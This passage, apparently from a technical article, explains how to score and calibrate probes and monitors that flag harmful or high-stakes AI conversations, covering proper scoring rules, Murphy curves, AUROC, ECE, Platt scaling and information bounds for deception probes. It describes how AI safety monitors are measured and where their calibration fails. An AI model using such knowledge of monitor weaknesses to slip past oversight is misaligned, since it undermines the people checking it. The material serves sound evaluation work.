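which is exactly log loss. The error rate puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where every mistake costs one half, so the mean loss there is half the error rate.

Apart from technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these losses over c. The weight at c is φ″(c), the second derivative of the convex curve φ that generates the score. For the Brier score φ″ is 2 everywhere, and for log loss it is 1/(c(1 − c)). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit the general result to two earlier works. Shuford, Albert and Massengill, in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), wanted to score students on the probabilities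 they gave to answers. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, developed the interpretation in terms of decisions. Parry (2016), in *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification*, shows how users can also start from the costs and construct a proper score for any misclassification loss they define.

Papers differ by a factor of 2 in how they relate the Brier score to the average loss. Flores and colleagues state that the Brier score equals the uniform average of the loss, but their proof ends with twice that average. Ehm and colleagues give the area as half the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the costs, so that the average equals the full Brier score and the loss at c = 0.5 equals the error rate. The factor never changes a ranking, but it does change the result when a Brier score is read as a cost per decision.

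Log loss weights c evenly on the scale of log-odds. The difference from the Brier score is largest where safety teams are likely to be:

| Range of c | How many times as bad a miss is | Brier weight, relative to first row | Log-loss weight, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/9 to 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9 to 99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 99 to 999 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

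The Brier score gives almost no weight to users for whom a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss gives them a lot of weight, but it gives the same weight to users for whom a false alarm is hundreds of times as bad as a miss, and few safety monitors have such users.

Accuracy is a worse fit than either. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a population in which everyone has a 45% to 49% chance of being sick. Calling everyone healthy minimises the error rate but finds none of the sick. Likewise, a monitor tuned for accuracy would not flag a conversation with a 49% chance of being harmful.

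### Murphy curves

Instead of choosing weights in advance, we can plot the mean loss against c. Ehm and colleagues call such a plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and trace the idea back to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. Here are the curves for probes A and B, each tested on 50 positive and 50 negative cases:

| Range of c | Mean loss, probe A | Mean loss, probe B |
|---|---|---|
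| 0 to 0.01 | 0.5c | 0.5c |
| 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.5c | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0.5(1 − c) | 0.04 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 0.5(1 − c) | 0.5(1 − c) |

At c = 0.05, all of A's probabilities are above the threshold, so its users flag every case. They raise 50 false alarms, each with a loss of 0.05, for a mean loss of 0.025. B's users raise four false alarms and miss four positives that B had given a probability of 0.01. Their mean loss is 0.04.

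The loss curves for A and B cross at 0.08 and 0.92. B has the lower loss between those points, where the Brier score puts most of its weight. A has the lower loss from 0.01 to 0.08 and from 0.92 to 0.99, and log loss weights those ranges heavily enough to rank A first. In those ranges, A's users flag either everything or nothing, which they could do without a probe, and B does worse than no probe because it is overconfident.

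If B reported 0.92 and 0.08 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, its curve would never be above A's. Its Brier score would be 0.074 against A's 0.100, and its log loss 0.279 against 0.362. No proper score could then rank A first, since every proper score is a weighted average of the curve's heights. On a finite test set, comparing the curves at each probability that either probe reported, and just below it, is enough to check that B's is never above A's.

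It may be uncommon for one probe to be at least as good as another at every c. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey, and one forecaster was at least as good as the other at every c in only 3 of the 45 pairs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects ROC curves to cross often because researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a 1998 study of ten datasets in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one dataset. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as their ROC curves do, so crossings are probably common among probes too.

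A lower curve in the test data can also be partly luck. Over 186 quarters, professional forecasters' probabilities of an American recession had a lower loss at every c than those from a simple statistical model, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at small values of c.

When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Among the solar-flare forecasts, Trinity College Dublin's had the lower loss for c up to about 0.30, and the Korean agency's had the lower loss above 0.50, which is why the Brier score and log loss ranked them differently. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), a paper on forecasts of financial risk, acknowledges that an inconclusive diagram is awkward for someone who has to make a decision.

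### Limiting the score to plausible costs

People who can't name one value of c can often rule out most of them. Flores and colleagues therefore average the loss over a plausible range only, from a to b. This needs no integration. They clip each probability to the range, replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b, and do the same to the labels, which stand for perfect predictions. With the constants and signs corrected, the mean loss is

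[Brier(clipped p) − Brier(clipped y)] / (2(b − a))

if c is uniform between a and b, and

[log loss(clipped p) − log loss(clipped y)] / (ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)))

if its log-odds are uniform. The published Brier formula lacks the 2, and the published log formula has the opposite sign. Both clipped scores are proper but not strictly proper.

Averaging over a limited range of c also explains what ε does in ordinary clipped log loss. Clipping at ε excludes users whose c is below ε or above 1 − ε, and otherwise only adds a constant to the score. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the score still includes users for whom a miss is a quadrillion times as bad as a false alarm.

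Suppose a developer tests two monitors on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| Probability reported | Monitor 1: harmful | Monitor 1: harmless | Monitor 2: harmful | Monitor 2: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 200 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 890 | 5 | 650 |

The developer thinks that a miss is somewhere between 19 and 99 times as bad as a needless review, so c lies between 0.01 and 0.05. Clipping turns 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10 into 0.05, and 0.005 into 0.01. A correct decision then adds nothing to the difference between the two Brier scores. A false alarm adds 0.05² − 0.01² = 0.0024, and a miss adds 0.99² − 0.95² = 0.0776. Monitor 1 has 10 false alarms and 20 misses, so its mean loss is

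(10 × 0.0024 + 20 × 0.0776) / 1,000 / (2 × 0.04) = 0.0197

Monitor 2 has 250 false alarms and 5 misses, which gives 0.0124.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 92% |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Log loss | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Mean loss, c uniform from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.0197 | 0.0124 |
| Mean loss, log-odds of c uniform over the same range | 0.0198 | 0.0111 |

Monitor 1 scores better on all three standard measures, but Monitor 2 is the better choice for this developer. Flagging every conversation would have a mean loss of 0.027 over the first of these ranges, so both monitors are worth using.

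Flores and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real data on breast-cancer risk. Doctors offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, but guidelines put that threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Of the four models compared, one had been modified in training to perform well near a threshold of 2%. It had the worst log loss and the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the lowest loss on both clipped scores within the 1.66% to 3% range.

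Flores and colleagues suggest setting the range by asking which thresholds are so low that the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and which are so high that nobody would demand that much certainty before acting. They consider this easier than specifying a full probability distribution over c, since experts can often give bounds but seldom know how to describe the spread between them. The developer should set the range before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that favors the probe they prefer.

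### AUROC as a cost assumption

AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it may seem to avoid the question of costs. Hand showed that, if users always choose the best threshold for their costs, AUROC also corresponds to an average loss. For a calibrated probe and a base rate π, the relation is

AUROC = 1 − (mean loss) / (2π(1 − π))

where each value of c comes from the probe's own score on a randomly chosen test case. Two probes with different scores are therefore judged on different costs. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers marked in different units.

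Recalibrating the two monitors on these data leaves their AUROCs unchanged, at 0.894 for Monitor 1 and 0.907 for Monitor 2. After recalibration, Monitor 1's AUROC puts 91% of its weight on a miss being 44.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and 9% on a false alarm being 8 times as bad as a miss. Monitor 2's AUROC puts 65.5% on a miss being 130 times as bad as a false alarm, 22.5% on a miss being 8 times as bad, and 12% on a false alarm being 1.4 times as bad as a miss. AUROC happens to give the higher score to the monitor that suits the developer, but nobody would choose these ratios, let alone a different set for each monitor.

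In reply, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, pointed out that the incoherence comes from assuming that the user picks the best threshold. They instead draw c uniformly from 0 to 1 and independently use the score of a random case as the threshold. The expected loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every classifier. The mathematics is right, but it describes a user who ignores the costs when setting the threshold, so even a perfect ranking has a substantial expected loss. This interpretation makes AUROC coherent, but not a good guide for a developer who will choose the threshold carefully. Under either argument, AUROC remains a valid measure of ranking.

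Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. The original version centres that distribution on c = 0.5, which is a poor default for a monitor whose misses are much worse than its false alarms.

Accuracy and AUROC are the most common scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, while 78.8% at CHIL reported AUROC. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as the Brier score or log loss. The researchers checked only a few of the model's labels by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between these scores and proper scores is too wide for occasional labelling errors to explain. The survey covered classifiers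 of all kinds, not probes in particular.

### What if nobody knows c?

One objection is that nobody can say how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe. Hand calls the relative costs of errors "typically extremely difficult to determine" even in finance and medicine, where there are many past cases to learn from. For a catastrophe that has never happened, reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of thousands.

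Using a score with no explicit c doesn't solve this, because the score still has weights. But a rough comparison of how bad the two errors are is often enough to choose a monitor. In the range where the developer's costs lie, Monitor 2 raises 240 more false alarms than Monitor 1 and misses 15 fewer harmful conversations, so it is better if a miss is more than 240/15 = 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts that ratio at 30 and someone who puts it at 150 can therefore both choose Monitor 2.

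When the plausible range of c covers several orders of magnitude, the weighting across that range matters. Suppose c could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred. A uniform average puts 90% of its weight on values above one in a thousand, so it mostly reflects the least worried users. An average that is uniform in log-odds gives about a quarter of the weight to each factor of ten, so the clipped log loss is the more natural choice.

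A range stops helping when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is more than 199 times as bad, c is below 0.005 and users of either monitor should flag everything. If it is a million times as bad, a probe could save them work only if it identified conversations with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and no ordinary test set could confirm that. It would then make more sense to look for a first response that takes less work, such as a check by a second model, than to keep comparing probes.

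Another reply is to fix a budget of false alarms. With FP false alarms and TP detections among P harmful cases, the total loss is

c × FP + (1 − c)(P − TP)

If every probe has the same FP, the probe with the most detections has the lowest loss whatever c is. This is a good reason to report detection at a fixed false-positive rate, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their probes for high-stakes interactions. Flores and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed number of flags, which suits a team that can review only a limited number of conversations a day.

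But the budget also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the developer allows false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, or 9 of the 900, and flags at random among tied scores, Monitor 1 catches 72 of the 100 harmful conversations and Monitor 2 catches about 13, which reverses the ranking again. With Monitor 2, this budget leaves about 98 conversations unflagged in a group where 58% are harmful. That makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. A developer who believes that a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm should raise the budget before using it to choose between the monitors.

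## What does calibration tell us about a probe, and what does it leave out?

A threshold set from the costs of error works as intended only if the probe's probabilities match what happens. A probe is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of s, the property is present in a share s of them:

Pr(y = 1 | p = s) = s, for every s that the probe reports

Calibration is a weaker condition than reporting the true probability for each activation, because it groups prompts by the probe's output rather than by their activations. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to two equally common kinds of prompt, one harmful 20% of the time and the other 80% of the time. The probe is calibrated, because half of the prompts that get 0.5 are harmful, but it gives the wrong probability for both kinds.

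### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of the property against the predicted probability. The points of a calibrated probe lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point above the diagonal means that the property is more common than predicted. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) draws such a diagram from 123 rain forecasts published in 1920, grouped into bins ten percentage points wide. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), so that bin's point lies above the diagonal.

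Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin k holds n_k of the N cases, with an average predicted probability p_k and an observed frequency o_k, then

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |o_k − p_k|

Probe A gave a probability of 0.8 to 50 cases, of which 45 were positive, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 5 were positive. The observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, so its ECE is 0.10. Probe B gave 0.99 and 0.01 to groups with observed frequencies of 0.92 and 0.08, so its ECE is 0.07. A is underconfident because its probabilities are too close to 0.5. B is overconfident.

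A and B report only two values each, so the grouping is obvious. Most probes give a different probability to every case, so their ECE depends on the bins. If we treat each of the 1920 forecasts as the midpoint of its bin, the ECE is about 0.05 with ten or five bins but about 0.03 with two, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE instead. With one case per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the ECE becomes the mean absolute error, an improper score that rewards overconfidence.

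Small changes in the bins can also change the diagram. In a 2020 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams. Their later paper quotes a review warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, one of which measures calibration. Group the cases by the probability they received, so that every case in group k has the same p_k. Let w_k = n_k/N be the group's share of all cases, and let ō be the base rate in the test set. Within a group, the mean Brier score is

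o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k² = (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be strictly proper, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k)

The average of o_k² equals ō² plus the variance of the o_k around ō, so the second sum is ō(1 − ō) − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)². Therefore

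Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when the probe sorts the cases into groups with very different outcome frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every probe on a given test set.

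Log loss splits in the same way, with KL divergences instead of squared differences and the entropy H instead of ō(1 − ō):

Log loss = Σ w_k KL(o_k‖p_k) − Σ w_k KL(o_k‖ō) + H(ō)

Both splits are exact only when all the cases in a group have the same predicted probability. Wider bins leave a remainder.

### Probes A and B after recalibration

Recalibrating a probe replaces each of its outputs with the observed frequency of positive cases among the inputs that received that output. This removes the reliability term and leaves the resolution and uncertainty terms unchanged. After recalibration, probe A would report 0.9 and 0.1, and probe B would report 0.92 and 0.08.

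| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, A | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 0.1000 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score, B | 0.0049 | 0.1764 | 0.2500 | 0.0785 | 0.0736 |
| Log loss, A | 0.037 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| Log loss, B | 0.099 | 0.414 | 0.693 | 0.378 | 0.279 |

B is now better on both scores, as it already was on accuracy. Its AUROC is also higher, at 0.92 against 0.90, and recalibration doesn't change that. B separated the two classes better even before recalibration, but its overconfidence made its raw log loss worse than A's. A's 0.016 lead in raw log loss was its 0.062 advantage in reliability minus its 0.046 disadvantage in resolution.

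Raw log loss ranked A first because of how the probes map their scores to probabilities. Recalibrated log loss ranks the probes by the information in their scores. It should therefore be used to compare how much the activations reveal about a property, while raw log loss should be used if the probe's probabilities will be used unchanged.

The table also shows that the Brier score and log loss can rank probes differently on calibration. Probe B is better calibrated by ECE and the Brier score, but probe A is better calibrated by log loss, which penalizes the gap between 0.99 and 0.92 more heavily because it is near certainty.

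The solar-flare forecasts show both effects. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Korean agency's forecasts had lower Brier miscalibration than Trinity College Dublin's (0.007 against 0.034), but also lower resolution (0.035 against 0.052). The Korean forecasts have the better raw Brier score, but subtracting the miscalibration leaves about 0.18 for them and 0.16 for Trinity's, which makes Trinity's better. Under log loss, the Korean forecasts' miscalibration is infinite, even though their reliability curve stays close to the diagonal.

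### Calibrated but useless

A probe that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated, because all the cases fall in one group and the frequency in that group is the base rate. Its resolution is zero, so its output doesn't help users distinguish one case from another. On the test set for A and B, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0, which is lower than either probe's.

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, illustrate this with a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 75% of the time and hard ones 25% of the time. Half of the questions are easy. Three probes predict whether the model will succeed:

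| Probe | Easy | Hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | infinite |
| Correct | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.188 | 0.562 |

The correct probe has the same ECE as the constant probe and the same AUROC as the overconfident one. It has the best Brier score, but the other two probes tie on that measure, even though the constant probe lacks information and the overconfident probe has it but overstates it.

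Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are. Many machine-learning papers report ECE with accuracy or AUROC to make up for what ECE leaves out. But if one classifier has lower ECE and the other has higher accuracy, readers can't tell from those two measures which to use. A proper score lets them choose because it accounts for both calibration and resolution.

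They also object to how ECE measures calibration. The absolute difference |o_k − p_k| doesn't come from any proper score, so ECE can't serve as the calibration term in a decomposition like Murphy's. Researchers usually calculate the bin frequencies from the test data, which makes a calibrated classifier look slightly miscalibrated. And an ECE of, say, 0.05 doesn't show how much of the classifier's loss is due to miscalibration.

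One speech system had a log loss almost twice that of always giving the base rate. Recalibration removed 99.6% of the loss, yet the system's expected calibration error (ECE) had been only 0.086 beforehand. A version of ECE for more than two classes, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its chosen class, gave 0.018. A better-calibrated classifier can also have a higher log loss than a worse-calibrated one. Of two image classifiers, the first was well calibrated after correction, while miscalibration made up about 20% of the second's log loss, but the second still had the lower log loss.

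Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration measures only for diagnosis during development. They propose the calibration loss, which is how much the proper score on the test cases improves after applying a recalibration step fitted on separate data. This is the gain a developer would get by adding that step.

The argument is convincing as a rule for ranking probes, but calibration provides one guarantee that a good average score doesn't. If a probe is calibrated on the cases it will be used on, a user who sets the threshold at c never does worse on average than by ignoring the probe, whatever c is. B's Brier score is far better than the constant probe's, but its Murphy curve showed that at c = 0.05 its users would do better to flag everything. Ferrer and Ramos's advice also covers this example, because they recommend scoring classifiers by the actual costs wherever these are known.

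### How to recalibrate a probe

All the usual methods start from labelled cases that the developer didn't use to train the probe. A probe fits its training data too well, so its probabilities on that data are a poor guide to how it will perform on new cases. The labelled cases should also resemble those the probe will be used on.

Platt scaling fits a second, very small logistic regression on top of the probe. Let z be the probe's log-odds, or any other score. The method works as follows:

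1. Run the fixed probe on the labelled cases and record z for each.
2. Find the numbers a and d that minimise the log loss of p′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + d))).
3. Apply the same formula to every new case.

The number a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and d shifts them. Probe A's log-odds are ±1.39 and should be ±2.20, so a is 1.58. Probe B's are ±4.60 and should be ±2.44, so a is 0.53. Because the errors are symmetrical, d is 0 for both. If a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, so the AUROC does too. The method also produces probabilities for probes that don't output any, such as those based on a difference between average activations.

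Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs little data, but it can correct only errors of this shape. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the logistic curve fits badly if the developer applies it to an overconfident classifier's probabilities, and that it can miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated. Applying the curve to log-odds instead avoids the second problem, since a = 1 and d = 0 leave the probabilities unchanged. Temperature scaling, a common simplification, fixes d at 0, so it can't correct a probe whose probabilities are all too low.

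Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best fit under that assumption:

1. Sort the cases by score and start with each case as its own block, with a value of 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one up, merge the two and give the new block the average of its labels.
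3. Repeat until the values never fall as the score rises.

For the ten invented prompts used earlier to explain thresholds, the result is:

| Prompt | J | I | H | G | F | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| High-stakes? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
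| Recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Prompt F is high-stakes but scores lower than E, which isn't, so the algorithm merges them. It merges D and C for the same reason. The resulting fit is the best possible on these prompts under every proper score, but it can easily overfit. Ten prompts are too few to justify the zeros and ones in the last row, and a single new prompt that contradicted one of them would make the log loss infinite.

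Dimitriadis and colleagues built their CORP method on this algorithm to remove the choice of bins:

1. Recalibrate the probabilities with pool-adjacent-violators on the test set itself.
2. Plot the recalibrated probabilities against the original ones. This is the reliability diagram, and its flat stretches are the bins.
3. Calculate the mean score of the original probabilities, of the recalibrated ones, and of a constant forecast equal to the base rate.
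4. Subtract the recalibrated score from the original score to get the miscalibration, and from the constant's score to get the discrimination, which corresponds to Murphy's resolution. The constant's score is the uncertainty.

On the ten prompts, the original Brier score is 0.144, the recalibrated score is 0.100 and the constant score is 0.240. Miscalibration is therefore 0.144 − 0.100 = 0.044, and discrimination is 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140. With log loss, the three scores are 0.430, 0.277 and 0.673, so miscalibration is 0.153 and discrimination is 0.396. The split works for any proper score, is always exact and never gives a negative component. It matches Murphy's decomposition for probes like A and B, which report a few distinct values and whose observed frequencies rise with those values.

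CORP will usually measure some miscalibration on a finite test set, even for a calibrated probe, because the algorithm fits the noise in the labels. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal by simulating outcomes from the probe's own probabilities and repeating the fit. A curve that stays inside the band is compatible with good calibration.

### The high-stakes probes

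McKenzie and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for their three best kinds of probe on six datasets. Most of the curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes relative to labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Calibration was worst on a set of mental-health posts and a set of medical dialogues. The medical set had only 86 test cases, so noise may explain its curve. On the mental-health posts, the probes also ranked cases worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers did, which suggests that they had not learned what makes those posts high-stakes, a problem recalibration can't fix. Most of the language-model classifiers were poorly calibrated too, so miscalibration isn't specific to probes.

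It is uncertain how far the underestimate would carry over to real conversations, because McKenzie and colleagues changed the observed frequencies when they balanced each test set to be half high-stakes and removed the conversations that GPT-4o had classified as ambiguous. The labels are also only a stand-in for the real stakes, although people agreed with them 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

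### The success probes

Paganelli and colleagues give a more complete evaluation by reporting AUROC, the Brier score, log loss and ECE for the same probes. Their probes predict whether a language model will solve a mathematics problem before it starts its answer. The researchers translated 3,000 English problems into nine other languages and collected five answers to each version from eight open models or settings. For each model, they fitted a linear regression to predict the share of correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt, limiting predictions to between 0 and 1. They trained one probe on 2,100 English problems and another on 210 problems in each of the ten languages.

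Here are the averages over the eight models on the nine languages other than English, with probes trained on 2,100 problems in the test language for comparison:

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| All ten languages | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| The test language | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

The English probes kept much of their ability to rank problems, but their ECE was about three times that of probes trained in the test language. One likely reason is that the models do worse in other languages. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for instance, solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili.

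In a second experiment, probes on that Qwen3 model's activations predicted the success of all eight models. The researchers recalibrated the English-trained probes by Platt scaling, using validation problems in the other nine languages. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Probe | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
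| Low | English | 0.584 | 0.232 | 2.110 | 0.189 |
| Low | English, recalibrated | 0.584 | 0.196 | 0.581 | 0.061 |
| Low | All languages | 0.712 | 0.174 | 0.522 | 0.032 |
| High | English | 0.545 | 0.140 | 1.350 | 0.123 |
| High | English, recalibrated | 0.545 | 0.126 | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| High | All languages | 0.693 | 0.114 | 0.427 | 0.048 |

At low effort, recalibration cut the log loss by almost three quarters without changing AUROC, but the recalibrated probe is still nearly useless. The model solved about 73% of the problems in these nine languages, and always predicting 73% would give a log loss of 0.584.

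At high effort, log loss ranks the probes differently from the other scores. The recalibrated English probe has a lower log loss than the probe trained on all languages, although its AUROC is only 0.545 against 0.693. Always predicting the average success rate of 85% would also give a log loss of 0.419, so a probe with almost no information beats an informative one on this measure. The comparison is uneven because the researchers did not recalibrate the all-language probe. Its log loss is probably raised by predictions cut off at exactly 0 or 1, where a wrong prediction gets a very large penalty. The Brier score limits that penalty, and the informative probe scores better on it.

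ECE and the proper scores can also conflict. For one of the other models, recalibration slightly improved both the Brier score and log loss but raised the ECE from 0.133 to 0.141. The recalibration applied a single correction to all nine languages, so it couldn't remove errors that differed between languages.

### When does miscalibration matter?

Miscalibration does no harm if people use only the order of the scores. A team that reviews the 100 most suspicious conversations each day will pick the same ones with or without Platt scaling. Miscalibration also does little harm if the developer chooses the threshold from error rates on labelled data, though that threshold may not work on real traffic. In a post summarising their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say that their probes' poor calibration isn't necessarily a problem for filtering, but that decisions affecting users would require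 a correction.

Calibration matters when someone takes a probe's output literally as a probability, such as a reviewer reading probe B's "1%" or a developer setting the threshold at c. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that when misclassification costs change, a developer with calibrated probabilities can adjust the threshold to match instead of searching for a new one.

Calibration also matters when a system combines or compares several scores. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's output with a larger model's for the uncertain cases, which makes sense only if the two are on similar scales. Paganelli and colleagues tested a comparison of scores by sending each problem to the model with the highest predicted chance of success. With the raw English probes, the chosen models solved 80.8% of the problems. Recalibration raised this to 85.0%, even though each probe ranked the problems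 as before, but the recalibrated system chose more expensive models. With probes trained on all languages, the chosen models solved 86.6%, because these probes had better information as well as better calibration.

Calibration errors that differ between groups can harm even a filter that uses only the order of scores. Suppose a probe ranks conversations well within each language but gives systematically lower scores in Swahili than in Italian. A single threshold will miss a larger share of the harmful conversations in Swahili. A reliability diagram that pools all languages may not show this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A developer who plans to use one threshold for everyone should plot a separate diagram for each large group of users.

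## Does a low log loss or KL divergence show that a model represents a property?

A low log loss shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, and it gives a lower bound on the amount. This is weaker evidence of representation than it sounds, because the prompt already contained the same information. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how easy the information is to extract and to test whether the model uses it.

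### A minimum number of bits

Let Y be the label and R the activation. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Y|R) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. A probe's expected log loss is this remaining entropy plus a KL divergence, so it can't be below H(Y|R), and therefore

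I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derive this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and argue that estimating mutual information is the natural goal of probing.

Probe A had a log loss of 0.362 nats on balanced labels, whose entropy H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The activations therefore contain at least 0.331 nats of information about the label. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to about 0.48 bits, of the one bit needed to determine each label.

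Every probe gives a valid minimum for how much information the activations contain about the property, and the best probe gives the highest, most useful minimum. Probe B's raw log loss of 0.378 gives a minimum of 0.45 bits, and its recalibrated loss of 0.279 raises that to 0.60. If A and B read the same activations, those activations contain at least 0.60 bits of information about the property. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

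A high log loss doesn't show that information is missing. Paganelli and colleagues' English-trained probe for gpt-oss-20b at low effort had a log loss of 2.110, compared with 0.584 from always predicting the average success rate, so the minimum information calculated from it is negative and therefore uninformative. A probe trained on all ten languages had a log loss of 0.522 on the same activations, which gives a minimum of 0.062 nats.

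The bound holds for the expected loss, but a test set gives only an estimate of it. With 100 cases, probe A's minimum has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.60 bits. Probe B's interval before recalibration is wider, from 0.10 to 0.81 bits, because eight confident mistakes account for nearly all of its loss. The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test set. If the property is present in 2% of real conversations, H(Y) is 0.14 bits, so the activations in those conversations can't contain 0.48 bits about the property.

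McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a more general limit in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Without assumptions about the data, no method can use N samples to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that mutual information is much above 2 ln N + 5 nats. This limit matters for quantities with hundreds of bits of information, but not for a yes-or-no label, which has at most one bit.

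### The information ceiling

Gao's proposition about the limit on probes follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computation can't add information. If O is everything the model received and A is the activation, then I(Y;A|O) = 0, so the activation adds nothing for someone who has O and unlimited computing power. It may add something for a user of the monitor who can't see part of the input, such as a hidden system prompt. Gao requires anyone who claims this to state which part of the input was left out.

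Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model never gives two different sentences the same activations, which is very likely when each activation has hundreds of numbers. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the text does. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so an untrained network contains just as much information as a trained one if it also gives different sentences different activations.

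If a deception probe shows that a model's activations contain at least 0.48 bits of information about deception, the transcript also contains at least 0.48 bits, and so would the activations of a suitable network with random weights. The bound therefore doesn't show whether training gave the model a concept of deception.

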